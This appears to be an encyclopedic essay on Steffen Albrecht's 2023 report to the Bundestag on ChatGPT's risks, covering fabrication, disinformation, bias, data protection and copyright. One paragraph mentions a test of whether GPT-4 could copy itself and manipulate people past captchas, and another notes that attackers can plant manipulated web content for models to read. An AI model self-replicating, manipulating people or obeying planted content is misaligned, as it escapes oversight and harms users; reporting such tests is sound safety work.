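# Steffen Albrecht's 2023 report to the Bundestag on the risks and social effects of ChatGPT

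## How the report came about and how it reasons

Steffen Albrecht's *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (2023) is a background paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament, on how ChatGPT and similar systems work, what people might use them for, and how that use could affect society. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers its users in written conversation. The US company OpenAI opened it to the public on 30 November 2022, and about two months later it had a reported 100 million monthly users. It runs on a language model, a computer model that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can continue or answer text. Such models had existed for years, but ChatGPT brought one to a wide public, and members of the Bundestag wanted to know what the consequences would be.

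Albrecht wrote the paper at the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which advises parliament and its committees. Technology assessment is research on the possible benefits, harms and policy questions of a technology, done for the people who have to decide about it. An institute of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run TAB since 1990, under a contract that goes out to tender every five years. The Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment has political control. Each parliamentary group in the committee sends one member to a small rapporteur group, which usually meets monthly and works by consensus. It prepares the decisions on which studies TAB takes on and whether to accept the final reports.

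### Ten weeks from commission to publication

The committee commissioned the study on 10 February 2023. According to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023), the members wanted an analysis of technical, social and ethical effects, with a focus on schools, universities and vocational training. They gave TAB two months.

At that point, the committee could have learned little about ChatGPT from the ministries. On 10 March, six weeks before Albrecht's paper, the federal government (Bundesregierung) published *Zum Textgenerator ChatGPT des Unternehmens Open AI*, its answer to a list of questions from the opposition party AfD. Several agencies, including the federal office for IT security, had tried the chatbot. The government saw great potential for language models in public administration, but said the scientific information did not yet allow a conclusive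 assessment of whether the risks outweighed the benefits in any particular area.

Albrecht stopped collecting material on 24 March, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more powerful successor model, and added later information only in exceptional cases. The committee published the paper on 21 April. TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023) describes the paper as the basis for a committee debate five days later.

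That debate was held in public on 26 April. The Bundestag's agenda, *Tagesordnung* (2023), lists Albrecht and six other experts: Dirk Engling of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association; Tina Klüwer and Rasmus Rothe of the KI Bundesverband, an association of AI companies; and the professors Kristian Kersting, Judith Simon and Doris Weßels.

### What the evidence can bear

TAB normally commissions reports from outside experts, but there was no time for that here. Albrecht searched the literature, went to events about ChatGPT and held two online workshops. The first, on 1 February, was with staff of the Karlsruhe institute, before the formal commission had arrived. The second, on 15 March, was with colleagues from EPTA, the network of technology assessment bodies that serve European parliaments. There was hardly any research yet on non-technical questions about ChatGPT, so he relied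 more than usual on online media and social networks. He likens the procedure to crowdsourcing. The main aim was to gather a lot of knowledge and experience quickly and to collect critical questions, and well-established scientific evidence was secondary.

The claims in the paper are not all equally well supported. Albrecht relies largely on technical papers by the developers for his account of how the models are built, but largely on press reports, single incidents and other people's forecasts for their effects on people. He marks these weaker sources as such. His summary introduces the main risks as risks under current discussion, and much of the rest is what somebody "expects" or "fears". Even a physical quantity could be uncertain. Training GPT-3, a 2020 model from the same family, took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 400 average German households use in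 a year, but Albrecht lists rival estimates of 189 and 1,404 in a footnote. Since published figures for electricity differ more than sevenfold, forecasts about public trust or employment need much wider margins of error.

Albrecht makes fewer judgements of his own, and a fair test of the paper has to identify them. He thinks the models can be used responsibly only in fields where users can judge the quality of the output or where factual accuracy matters less. He rules out feeding sensitive health data into them without further data protection. He considers international rules particularly suitable for setting limits, such as the European Union's AI Act, which was still being negotiated. He finds it questionable to keep making the models bigger, because he doesn't expect enough progress to justify the resources. That judgement is a forecast about research, and a two-month literature survey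 gives it little support.

TAB's reports usually set out options for action, as its 2023 reports on bacteriophages and recycled materials did. Albrecht offers questions instead because, he argues, the technology was too new and changing too quickly for concrete options. On automated journalism, for instance, he asks how to enforce labelling duties and whether general law is enough for a service that people use individually but that reaches millions. This caution fits the evidence he had, but it gives members of parliament a list of things to watch without ranking what they could do about them.

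### The system under study

A language model of this kind turns the user's text into numbers and passes them through many layers of mathematical functions, where weighting factors called parameters determine how much each value counts. The result is a likely next word. The program adds this word to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Albrecht mentions the usual comparison with smartphone autocomplete.

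The comparison understates what a transformer, the type of network ChatGPT is built on, can do. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017. Earlier networks processed text in sequence, while a transformer takes in a whole sentence or paragraph at once and can detect connections between words that are far apart. It also runs efficiently on graphics processors working in parallel, so developers could enlarge both the models and their training data, the texts used to set a model's parameters.

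OpenAI trained ChatGPT in two stages. In pretraining, the model learned to continue text, which requires no human labels. OpenAI used a prepared collection of web pages, pages that users of forums such as Reddit had linked to, digitised books and Wikipedia articles. According to Albrecht, the company treated all of these as equal in principle and did not grade them for reliability. The data end in September 2021, so the model behind the free chatbot had no information about later events. In the second stage, fine-tuning with human feedback, people wrote sample answers and compared alternative answers from the model. OpenAI trained another model on those comparisons and used it to adjust the main one. Fine-tuning made the system good at conversation, and OpenAI also used it to suppress racist, dangerous or legally risky output. Neither stage ties a sentence to a source, so the system can fluently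 state things that have no basis in fact.

Albrecht is inconsistent about the size of the model behind ChatGPT. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens (words, parts of words or combinations of words). In his summary, Albrecht attributes the parameter and token figures to the model behind ChatGPT, but in chapter 2.1 he correctly attributes them to GPT-3 and explains that ChatGPT is based on a later family, GPT-3.5. The error doesn't affect his social analysis, but anyone who quotes the summary will repeat it. OpenAI had published no figures for GPT-4, the strongest OpenAI model he considers.

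He also reports a dispute over whether such systems understand anything. Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender describe them as "stochastic parrots", which string words together by statistical pattern without regard to meaning. Others thought that an ability to interpret tasks had emerged from the models' size, and expected more of it from larger models. In the next chapter, Albrecht sides with the critics and says the systems cannot develop understanding in the human sense. Most of his conclusions would hold even if he were wrong about this, because they depend only on the systems being often unreliable and always persuasive.

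### From property to setting to effect

Albrecht typically starts with a property of the technology or its market, considers it in a setting where people use the system, and asks how it affects them or their institutions. The setting matters most, because he holds that risks and benefits can be weighed only in concrete applications. For example, a tendency to make things up does little harm in programming, where errors are comparatively easy to find, but is a serious defect in medical advice.

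Albrecht explains step by step how a chatbot could harm people with psychological problems. The model generates its answers by probability, so even with better safeguards nobody can control exactly what it will write. Its elegant language can also hide a lack of expertise. If someone in an unstable state uses a freely available app in place of a diagnosis, an answer may unsettle or hurt them, and Albrecht cites a 2020 report of GPT-3 recommending suicide. Automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's results uncritically and act on them, adds to the danger. Albrecht himself infers that ChatGPT's opacity, command of language and worldwide fame probably strengthen this tendency.

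Albrecht also discusses the scenario's possible benefits. Chatbots could reach people who live far from any therapist, and some patients who have faced stigma may find it easier to confide in a machine. In a study by Sharma and colleagues (2022), members of an online support community found machine-written feedback empathetic, but humans had checked it first, so the result does not carry over to an app that somebody uses alone. The German Ethics Council, an advisory body Albrecht often draws on, also feared that chatbots might become a reason to cut professional services.

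Advocates present chatbots as the answer to a shortage of therapy places. Albrecht's own, more fundamental objection is that they should first ask why more people are falling ill. They might find that technology is among the causes of these people's stress.

Albrecht also reasons from the market. Training costs so much that only a few companies can pay for it, and he infers a risk of dependence from this concentration. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is the prominent example. Education, the committee's special interest, gets its own chapter and is the application he covers in most detail.

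An argument built like this can fail at any step. Developers may change the property, and Albrecht notes that they were already working to connect models to search engines, databases and calculation software, train them on images and sound as well as text, and make them smaller and cheaper to run. People may also use the systems in settings that nobody had considered in March 2023. He rightly calls his account of what the models can and cannot do a snapshot. When an effect he expected does not appear, it is useful to find out which step failed.

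Loss of human control has no heading in the table of contents and is not among the risks listed in the summary. The report's method also helps to explain this gap, because it starts with somebody using a system for a purpose, and a system that escapes its users' control is not an application. In footnote 31, Albrecht mentions a test of whether GPT-4 could go online by itself, copy itself, and manipulate people into helping it past captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. He cites the test as an example of OpenAI's precautions and gives no result. Footnote 67 concerns the open letter that called for a pause in AI development. The omission is understandable given the two months available and a brief centred on education, but the subject was already relevant. On 22 May 2023, a month after the paper appeared, Weßels (2023), in *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für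 Digitales*, told another Bundestag committee that AI agents, programs that split up a task and carry it out largely on their own, brought new challenges for human control.

### Reception and a second look

In the same statement, Weßels complained that German politics gave AI too little priority, moved too slowly and spread responsibility across too many offices. She urged the government to set up a new cross-ministry unit to monitor generative AI continuously and steer its development in good time. She does not refer to Albrecht's paper, but her proposal would have met its main need, which is for someone to keep pursuing the open questions it lists.

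TAB counted 8,862 downloads of the paper in 2023, the most for any of its publications that year. The runner-up, a study of power blackouts, had 5,020. Downloads don't measure influence on legislation, but the paper's effect inside TAB is easier to trace. TAB's leadership cited the study's quick completion as a further impetus for TA-Kompakt, a short format for especially topical subjects. The next study of this kind dealt with nuclear fusion.

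Albrecht returned to the subject a year later in *ChatGPT als doppelte Herausforderung für die Wissenschaft* (Albrecht 2024). The paper treats language models as a double challenge for his own field, which has to study them and may also end up working with them. He still could not tell how far the effects he had outlined would occur. In his view, technical development since the first paper had stayed within the possibilities and limits of the earlier systems. He added a risk to the mental health scenario, that people might become so dependent on chatbots that the number of mental illnesses rises.

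Most of the chapter applies the method to technology assessment itself. This work consists largely of finding, judging and rewriting texts, which language models are built to process. Albrecht thinks they could search literature in more languages than a human team could read, or draft sections of a report under time pressure. But he points out that their summaries leave things out, that they require laborious checking, and that the problem of confidential data is unsolved. He argues that weighing evidence or political options takes judgement that comes from experience and values. He also worries that an adviser who relies on a model could miss perspectives too new to be in its training data. For the time being, he considered any use in policy advice beyond experiments doubtful.

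## False and mass-produced text: effects on public debate and science

ChatGPT writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, and it cannot reliably show where a statement comes from. Albrecht traces much of his concern about journalism, public debate and research to these weaknesses. Readers can't recognise an error from the way a text is written, and some will act on it. Because ChatGPT makes text easy to produce, there are also many more texts that someone would have to check.

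### Why the models make things up

Specialists call it hallucination when a system gives a plausible answer that its data do not support. This happens because training never ties a sentence to a source. Fine-tuning also teaches the model to give an answer, so it may invent both a claim and the reference for it. Albrecht cites a 2022 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which larger pretrained models gave truthful answers less often than smaller ones, so increasing size alone did not seem likely to fix the problem.

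Albrecht also cites the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes a design decision sound like an illness. Bergstrom argues that ChatGPT has no model of what is known, so it responds with plausible, made-up language. More time or effort in development would not fix this, but new approaches in AI research could, at most. In a footnote, Albrecht suggests the milder German word "Fabulieren", roughly "telling tales".

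Bergstrom's argument implies that further development along the same lines won't solve the problem, but additions to the model might. Albrecht lists several that developers were discussing in early 2023: putting formalised knowledge into the training data, letting the model consult a store of knowledge while it answers, and having people rate answers for truth. He also notes that letting a model read the web creates a new danger, because an attacker can plant manipulated content for it to find.

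A chatbot can cite a real paper correctly and still mislead readers, because the journal may have retracted the paper and readers who don't click through won't find out. In a test recorded in the AI Incident Database, Weikuan Gu's team at the University of Tennessee asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

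The problem is harder to fix on the reader's side. People could once judge a text partly by its form, because clumsy language was a warning sign. When machine text is fluent, they have to assess the content, which takes knowledge and time. Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, makes readers less likely to do this, though Albrecht had only older research on how people work with machines and no experiment that measured the effect for ChatGPT.

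### When checking takes longer than writing

In 2021 the AI and Automation Lab at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, reported on its experiments with GPT-3, including an attempt to generate fact boxes about climate change automatically. The model produced texts full of invented and unsupported details. Editors could not tell from the wording which details were invented, and no statement came with a source, so they had to research each one almost from scratch and then correct the text. The team concluded that researching and writing the whole text themselves was easier and quicker than checking and correcting the model's version.

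This was one small trial with a model older than ChatGPT, and better models make fewer errors. But a newsroom still saves work only if checking a text takes less effort than writing one, and a lower error rate helps little as long as the editor doesn't know where the errors are.

Publishers can also save work by not checking machine-written text properly. From November 2022, the technology site CNET used an AI system to generate advice articles on personal finance and did not label them as machine-written. Most contained errors, and some plagiarised other journalists. CNET stopped after other media reported on the practice. Readers cannot tell from a label whether an article is accurate. The Arena Group, a magazine publisher, labelled its machine-written articles, but experts found factual mistakes in them too, for instance on health.

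The volume of generated text became a problem in itself within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT because too many looked right but were wrong. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting submissions in February 2023 when it was flooded with machine-written stories. Both relied on people to read what strangers sent in, and they couldn't add readers fast enough to keep up.

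### Cheaper and more persuasive disinformation

Text that is hard to check helps people who want to deceive. Albrecht relies on Goldstein and colleagues (2023), who expected language models to make disinformation campaigns cheaper and their messages more effective. He also cites an experiment in which Facebook users could hardly tell ChatGPT's posts from human ones, though he calls it ethically questionable because it was not transparent. At a Bundestag hearing a month after Albrecht's paper appeared, the law professor Philipp Hacker told members that experiments with ChatGPT and similar systems had produced both hate campaigns and the code to spread them (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung*, 2023).

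Researchers have since measured how persuasive chatbots are. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. They also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The participants lived in the UK and held 91,000 conversations, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and suitable instructions up to 27%. These percentages are relative increases in the persuasive effect, not the share of participants who changed their minds. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual had less effect.

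Albrecht attributes the danger largely to elegant language that hides a lack of expertise, but the experiments suggest a different mechanism. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the successful methods worked by getting the model to present a lot of information quickly, and that accuracy fell systematically where persuasiveness rose. This links disinformation to fabrication more closely than Albrecht could have known. A campaign that trains a chatbot only to persuade may unintentionally make it produce more false claims.

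A chatbot's persuasive effect on an individual is modest. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, summarise a study in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 people were randomly assigned to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Few people would change their vote over a shift of that size, but a few votes can be enough to decide a close election.

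A change in the attitudes people report in a survey may also not change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covers large experiments that measured both and reports sizeable effects on each. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that chatbots were more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. A fair comparison is hard to set up. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants talked with one of four chatbots about immigration while others watched a 30 to 60 second video of a human advocate. A difference between those groups could be due to having a conversation instead of watching a video, as much as to the persuader being a machine.

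The participants in all of these experiments had agreed to take part. A real campaign first has to get people's attention, and the evidence on that is weaker. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly now use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. But in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined known uses of AI in elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced similar material cheaply without AI. The forecast of more effective messages therefore has good experimental support, but it is doubtful that production costs were what limited disinformation.

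### Loss of trust without a deceiver

Public debate can also suffer when nobody intends harm. The German Ethics Council feared that machine-written posts would leave people unsure whom to hold responsible for a statement. People might then lose trust in debate, the chance of compromise, democratic processes, and their own judgement and ability to make a difference. Albrecht agrees that this could happen without manipulation, because texts that are not based on facts blur the line between truth and falsehood.

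Albrecht expects a similar effect from chatbots that take over from search engines. A chatbot gives a single answer instead of a list of pages whose publishers the user can see. That suits people who only look at the first few results, but they lose the context they need to judge the information and get less practice in judging it. Website operators lose visitors and the income they bring, and press publishers had already registered claims for payment. Albrecht also warns that competition between search companies could lead them to test their systems less carefully.

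Albrecht's footnotes include a case in which an error spread without anyone intending to deceive. Google's chatbot Bard falsely told a user that Google had shut it down. Several online media outlets reported the odd answer, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot then drew on those reports and repeated the false information to its own users.

By 2025, the leading assistants could search the web and cite sources, so the missing references that Albrecht criticised were no longer the norm. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common serious fault, affecting 31% of answers even though the assistants could cite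 sources, and 20% contained major inaccuracies. Broadcasters have an interest in bringing readers back to their own sites, and developers have since replaced the models.

These figures support the first part of the chain, that people receive faulty information from tools they consult in good faith. They don't show that trust in democracy has fallen as a result. Many other things affect such trust, and Albrecht proposes no way to separate out the effect of language models. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a brief for Austria's parliament updated in November 2024, repeats the concern, warning that people may trust machines when they shouldn't and that fake news could enable manipulation. The brief isn't independent confirmation, because the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB helped write it.

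### Detection, watermarks and the duty to label

Albrecht lists four possible defences against disinformation: software that recognises machine-written text, state regulation, monitoring of social media users, and media literacy training. Citing a newspaper article by Hsu and Thompson, he reports that these were considered insufficient.

In Helmholtz's interview *What ChatGPT means for education and science*, he said he highly doubted that software would soon be able to recognise AI text. Plagiarism software looks for passages that match existing texts, but a chatbot composes a new text word by word for each request. He considered watermarks more promising. These are patterns that developers build into the text, which a program can recognise but which don't disturb human readers. Watermarking only works if the developers take part.

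In the same interview, he said he had not signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models because lawmakers could not write rules that quickly. He also objected that the letter gave the impression that existing systems were harmless. This second objection is strong in the case of false and mass-produced text, since ChatGPT would have stayed online during a pause.

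In spring 2023, German law did not generally require AI text to be labelled, though exam regulations and the rules of good scientific practice usually did in their own fields. The European Union has since made labelling compulsory, and the main duties took effect on 2 August 2026, as Constantin reports in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026). Under the AI Act, companies that provide generative systems must mark the output in machine-readable form. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December, and that providers that don't comply risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the US company Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude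 models, and that experts reject the claim that watermarks make the writing worse.

The Act also obliges those who use the systems professionally to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Text needs no label, however, if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A site in CNET's position could therefore have an editor sign off its finance articles and publish them unlabelled. This exception makes sense if the review is thorough, but the Bavarian trial shows how much work that can be. People who run deceptive campaigns have no reason to comply, and they can run freely available models on their own computers and leave out the watermark. The duty to disclose is likely to help most with the honest use of AI, where the Ethics Council feared uncertainty about who is speaking.

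### Research under pressure to publish

A missing source does more damage in science than in a casual web search. A reference credits the person who had an idea, places the idea in context and ties it to a school of thought. Training removes this link, because a language model keeps patterns from millions of texts without recording which text contributed what. Albrecht concludes that researchers can use language models only under strict and laborious control.

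Albrecht doubts that they will always have time for it. Researchers are already under pressure to publish a lot, and reviewers can hardly examine everything carefully. If some scientists write faster with ChatGPT, the others face more competition and have little choice but to use it too, which further increases the number of papers. Fecher and Schulz, whom he quotes at length, point out that researchers also fall for plausible nonsense and that the pressure often makes them settle for plausibility. Some commentators hoped that a flood of such papers would at least expose the publishing system's faults.

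Albrecht sets three hoped-for benefits against these risks. Results could reach the public sooner, researchers could hand over routine writing and concentrate on discoveries, and those who don't write English well could compete more fairly for space in international journals. The last benefit is easy to underrate, because a language model's fluency is exactly what a scientist with good data but poor English can use.

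Early counts of AI text in journals depended on authors' carelessness. Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* reports that the news site 404 Media searched Google Scholar for a stock phrase in which chatbots mention their last knowledge update, and found 115 articles. The search missed articles whose authors had deleted the phrase. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications* (Kobak et al., 2025) used a better method. Kobak and colleagues searched more than 15 million abstracts for words that became much more frequent after ChatGPT's release, and estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The share was higher in countries such as China and South Korea than in English-speaking ones, which is consistent with the hope that language models make access fairer. The method can't show whether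 authors used a model to polish their wording or to invent findings.

Invented references are a clearer sign that nobody checked. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, examined the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and reported about 100 such references in some 50 papers, or roughly 1% of the total. Expert reviewers in the field that builds the models had missed them. GPTZero has a commercial interest in this finding, but anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists.

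The rules make authors responsible. *Textgenerierende KI und gute wissenschaftliche Praxis* (Frisch, Hagenström and Reeg, 2023), which draws on Albrecht's paper, argues that researchers must read the literature themselves, check every quotation and reference, and disclose their use of AI. A program cannot be an author because it can neither consent to publication nor answer for the content. But in a survey the article cites, a quarter of respondents from science and technology studies agreed that language models should be able to appear as co-authors.

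Albrecht told Helmholtz that the articles written with ChatGPT so far had not been very original, though he could only judge those whose authors had admitted using it. He also mentioned a study in which the system planned a series of chemical experiments and passed them to an automated pipetting machine. He took the study as a sign of how deeply research practice could change.

### Mathematics after 2023

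Albrecht's account of the models' limits in logic and mathematics is out of date. He reported wrong calculations with large numbers, faulty derivations, and ChatGPT's answer that ten kilograms of iron weigh more than ten kilograms of feathers. He also cited the view that such models cannot form abstractions. In 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and programs that check every logical step confirmed the proofs.

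On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model contributed the results themselves, whereas in early 2023 Albrecht saw such systems mainly helping scientists with writing and programming, and perhaps with ideas for experiments.

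OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. Three out of 722 is a small share, but it includes only the errors found within a day. The case also shows how a mistake spreads when a model builds one paper on another.

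Human readers have less to check when a manuscript comes with code for a proof checker, as about 45% of the manuscripts did, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026). The program does the laborious part, and a mathematician mainly has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the text. Specialists have to read the remaining 400 or so manuscripts line by line, and a model can write them much faster than people can referee them. Bayerischer Rundfunk faced the same imbalance with its fact boxes, and there is no proof checker for claims about the climate.

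## What training data bring with them: bias, personal data and copyright

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 220 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need almost 1,700 years to read them. Because nobody can read that much text, developers collect it by general rules and learn only later, if at all, what some of it contained. Once a model exists, they can't readily look up what it has retained or remove a single item. The problems of bias, data protection and copyright, which Albrecht discusses separately, all begin with this way of collecting text.

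### How bias gets into a model

Bias here means a distorted representation of groups or categories in a model's data or output. Some of it comes from the choice of sources, such as the web pages that OpenAI found through links on Reddit. Albrecht cites research by Ferrer and colleagues, who found prejudice about gender, religion and ethnicity in certain Reddit groups. The connection is plausible but indirect, because the prejudice was in what people wrote, and the pages they linked to may not share it. There is firmer evidence that bias in texts carries over into word embeddings, the lists of numbers that many language programs use to represent words, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016.

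Developers filter unwanted material out of their collections, and the filters can add further bias. If a filter treats the way a marginalised group speaks as undesirable, it removes texts by members of the group and leaves what other people write about them. Albrecht also mentions signs that some network designs and methods of generating text encourage bias, though research on this was at an early stage. Developers also compare models on standardised tests, many of which use mostly standard language. A model that has learned more from marginalised varieties may therefore score lower, which gives developers a reason to prefer a different one.

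Albrecht doubts that anyone can filter prejudice out of the training data. Filtering would take too much work, and even people with ample resources and good intentions have trouble recognising implicit prejudice in a text. He sees more hope in measures built into the system's design. These seem to have had some effect, since one of his sources found later versions of ChatGPT less prone to bias than earlier ones.

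He also warned that ChatGPT could strengthen standard English at the expense of dialects and slang. Bui and colleagues looked for a similar effect in German in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025). They gave models sentences in seven regional dialects together with standard German versions. All the models associated dialect speakers with more negative traits, and this prejudice also affected their decisions. It was stronger when the researchers explicitly described someone as a dialect speaker than when they only included text in dialect. The tasks were artificial, so they don't show how often dialect speakers are disadvantaged in practice, but they do show that models later than those of 2023 still had the problem.

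### What bias does to people

Albrecht discusses the consequences of bias in his chapter on law and public administration, where decisions directly and seriously affect citizens. He considers bias especially problematic when it involves the characteristics listed in Germany's equal treatment law: gender, racial attribution, religion or belief, sexual identity, disability and age.

A biased model may spread stereotypes about a group, describe it falsely or leave it out, which can change how the public sees that group. Bias can also affect what people receive, if an authority treats them unequally on the basis of a model's output. A system that works badly for some people also puts them at a disadvantage. They use it less, so developers get less feedback from them for improving the next version.

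Albrecht illustrates unequal treatment with the arrest of a Palestinian man in 2017. The man had written "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and an automatic translation into Hebrew turned the greeting into a call to attack. Israeli police arrested him and released him after the mistake came to light. Albrecht notes that the error happened because the system could not represent Arabic well. People who wrote in Arabic therefore ran a higher risk of such errors than people who wrote in languages it handled better. A test that only looks for insults and stereotypes would miss this kind of bias. The arrest also depended on the police acting on the translation, and someone who could read Arabic would have seen the mistake at once.

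The third effect is that misusing a language system, for instance to get at personal data, can have worse consequences for people who already need protection than for others. Bias and data protection overlap here, because a leaked address that would only annoy one person may endanger another.

### A political leaning without a clear cause

Hartmann and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT questions from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German online tool that compares a voter's answers with the positions of the parties. They concluded that ChatGPT had a pro-environmental, left-liberal leaning. Rozado found a similar leaning using standardised political tests from the English-speaking world. The training texts may lean that way, but fine-tuning or OpenAI's safeguards could also have caused this. Researchers who see only the answers can't separate these causes, and Albrecht left the question open.

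The finding has held up for newer models. Exler and colleagues used the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2025 Bundestag election in *Large Means Left* (2025) and again found a leaning towards left-wing parties, most clearly in larger models. The language of the questions also affected the answers. The cause is hard to identify because larger models often differ from smaller ones in their data and fine-tuning too. In a questionnaire, respondents must also take a position on every statement. A model that gives left-wing answers there may still give a balanced summary of pension reform, so these scores are weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

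Albrecht also reports a concern that the models may be conservative, in the literal rather than the party-political sense, because they learn from past texts. Users could adopt this outlook and lose sight of new ways of thinking.

### Personal data inside a model

Albrecht could not rule out that personal information had entered the model with the training data. Only effective filters could prevent this, and they are hard to build for so much text. After training, developers can't easily check which data the model contains, or correct or delete them. Outsiders can sometimes extract them, however, even if the developer doesn't know they are there. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered passages word for word from GPT-2, including names and contact details.

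European data protection law gives people a right to have false data about them corrected and, in many cases, to have data erased. These rights apply only to personal data, so it matters whether a trained model contains any. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that it does not, because a language model stores fragments of words and the relations between them. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter position in its Opinion 28/2024. It regards a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the data directly or obtain them, intentionally or not, by querying the model. Authorities have to assess this case by case.

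The board also clarified that developers don't necessarily need consent to train on such data. When Albrecht wrote, it was uncertain whether they could use it at all. They can rely on a "legitimate interest" if their purpose is lawful, they need the data for it, and the rights of the people affected don't outweigh it. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne accepted this ground in urgent proceedings in May 2025 and refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had informed its users and allowed them to object. Someone whose details a crawler collects from another person's website may never hear about it, so it's hard to infer from the ruling how courts would treat collection from the open web.

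The technical problem has changed less than the law. A provider can filter a person's name out of the model's answers, but the model may still contain that person's data.

### What users type in, and the Italian case

Data that users type into a chatbot are easier to manage, because the company knows where it stores them and can delete them. Albrecht worried that operators could misuse them. OpenAI's privacy terms were detailed but vague on this point, and some companies had forbidden their employees to use ChatGPT. He thought schools could use it only if they made sure they sent it no personal data. Four days after the paper appeared, OpenAI introduced a setting that lets users keep their conversations out of training. The company still receives the text, so the setting doesn't solve the schools' problem.

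At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The authority saw no legal basis for the mass collection of training data. It also objected to ChatGPT's false statements about people and the lack of an age check, and cited a data breach that had affected users' conversations and payment details. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after it had given people more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training, and had started asking users their age.

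Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in December 2024, and the company challenged the fine in court. Albrecht counted Italy's earlier block of ChatGPT among the first steps to protect consumers. Within weeks, the block gave people more information about how their data were used and more ability to refuse that use. But OpenAI could return to the Italian market without removing anyone's data from the trained model, which Albrecht considered the hardest part of the problem to correct.

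### May developers train on protected works?

Section 44b of the German Copyright Act, which implements an EU directive, allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis to obtain information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Rights holders can opt out, and anyone who makes copies must delete them once the analysis no longer requires them. Albrecht could not tell whether training language models met these conditions, and newspaper publishers disputed that it did.

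How copyright applies depends on what a court has to examine. Verfassungsblog (2025) distinguishes between training, which usually requires copies of the works, the model itself, and the model's output. A case in Hamburg concerned a stage before training. A photographer sued LAION, a non-profit organisation, for downloading one of his pictures while assembling a dataset for AI training. The Regional Court dismissed the case on 27 September 2024 under a separate exception for scientific research, and the Higher Regional Court confirmed the result in December 2025. The judges did not have to decide whether a finished model contained the picture.

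A Munich court had to examine finished models when GEMA, which manages the rights of composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA largely won on 11 November 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form and regarded this as copying. Although a language model has no separate file containing the lyrics, the probabilities of successive tokens in memorised passages are often close to 100%, as Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains, so word-by-word prediction reproduces the text.

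The court found that section 44b did not cover the memorisation of lyrics, because memorised lyrics serve no further purpose in the analysis and remain in the model. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the judges considered this too clear to need consulting the EU Court of Justice. The duty to delete strengthens their reading, because an exception for temporary copies is hard to apply to a model that may keep a copy for as long as it exists.

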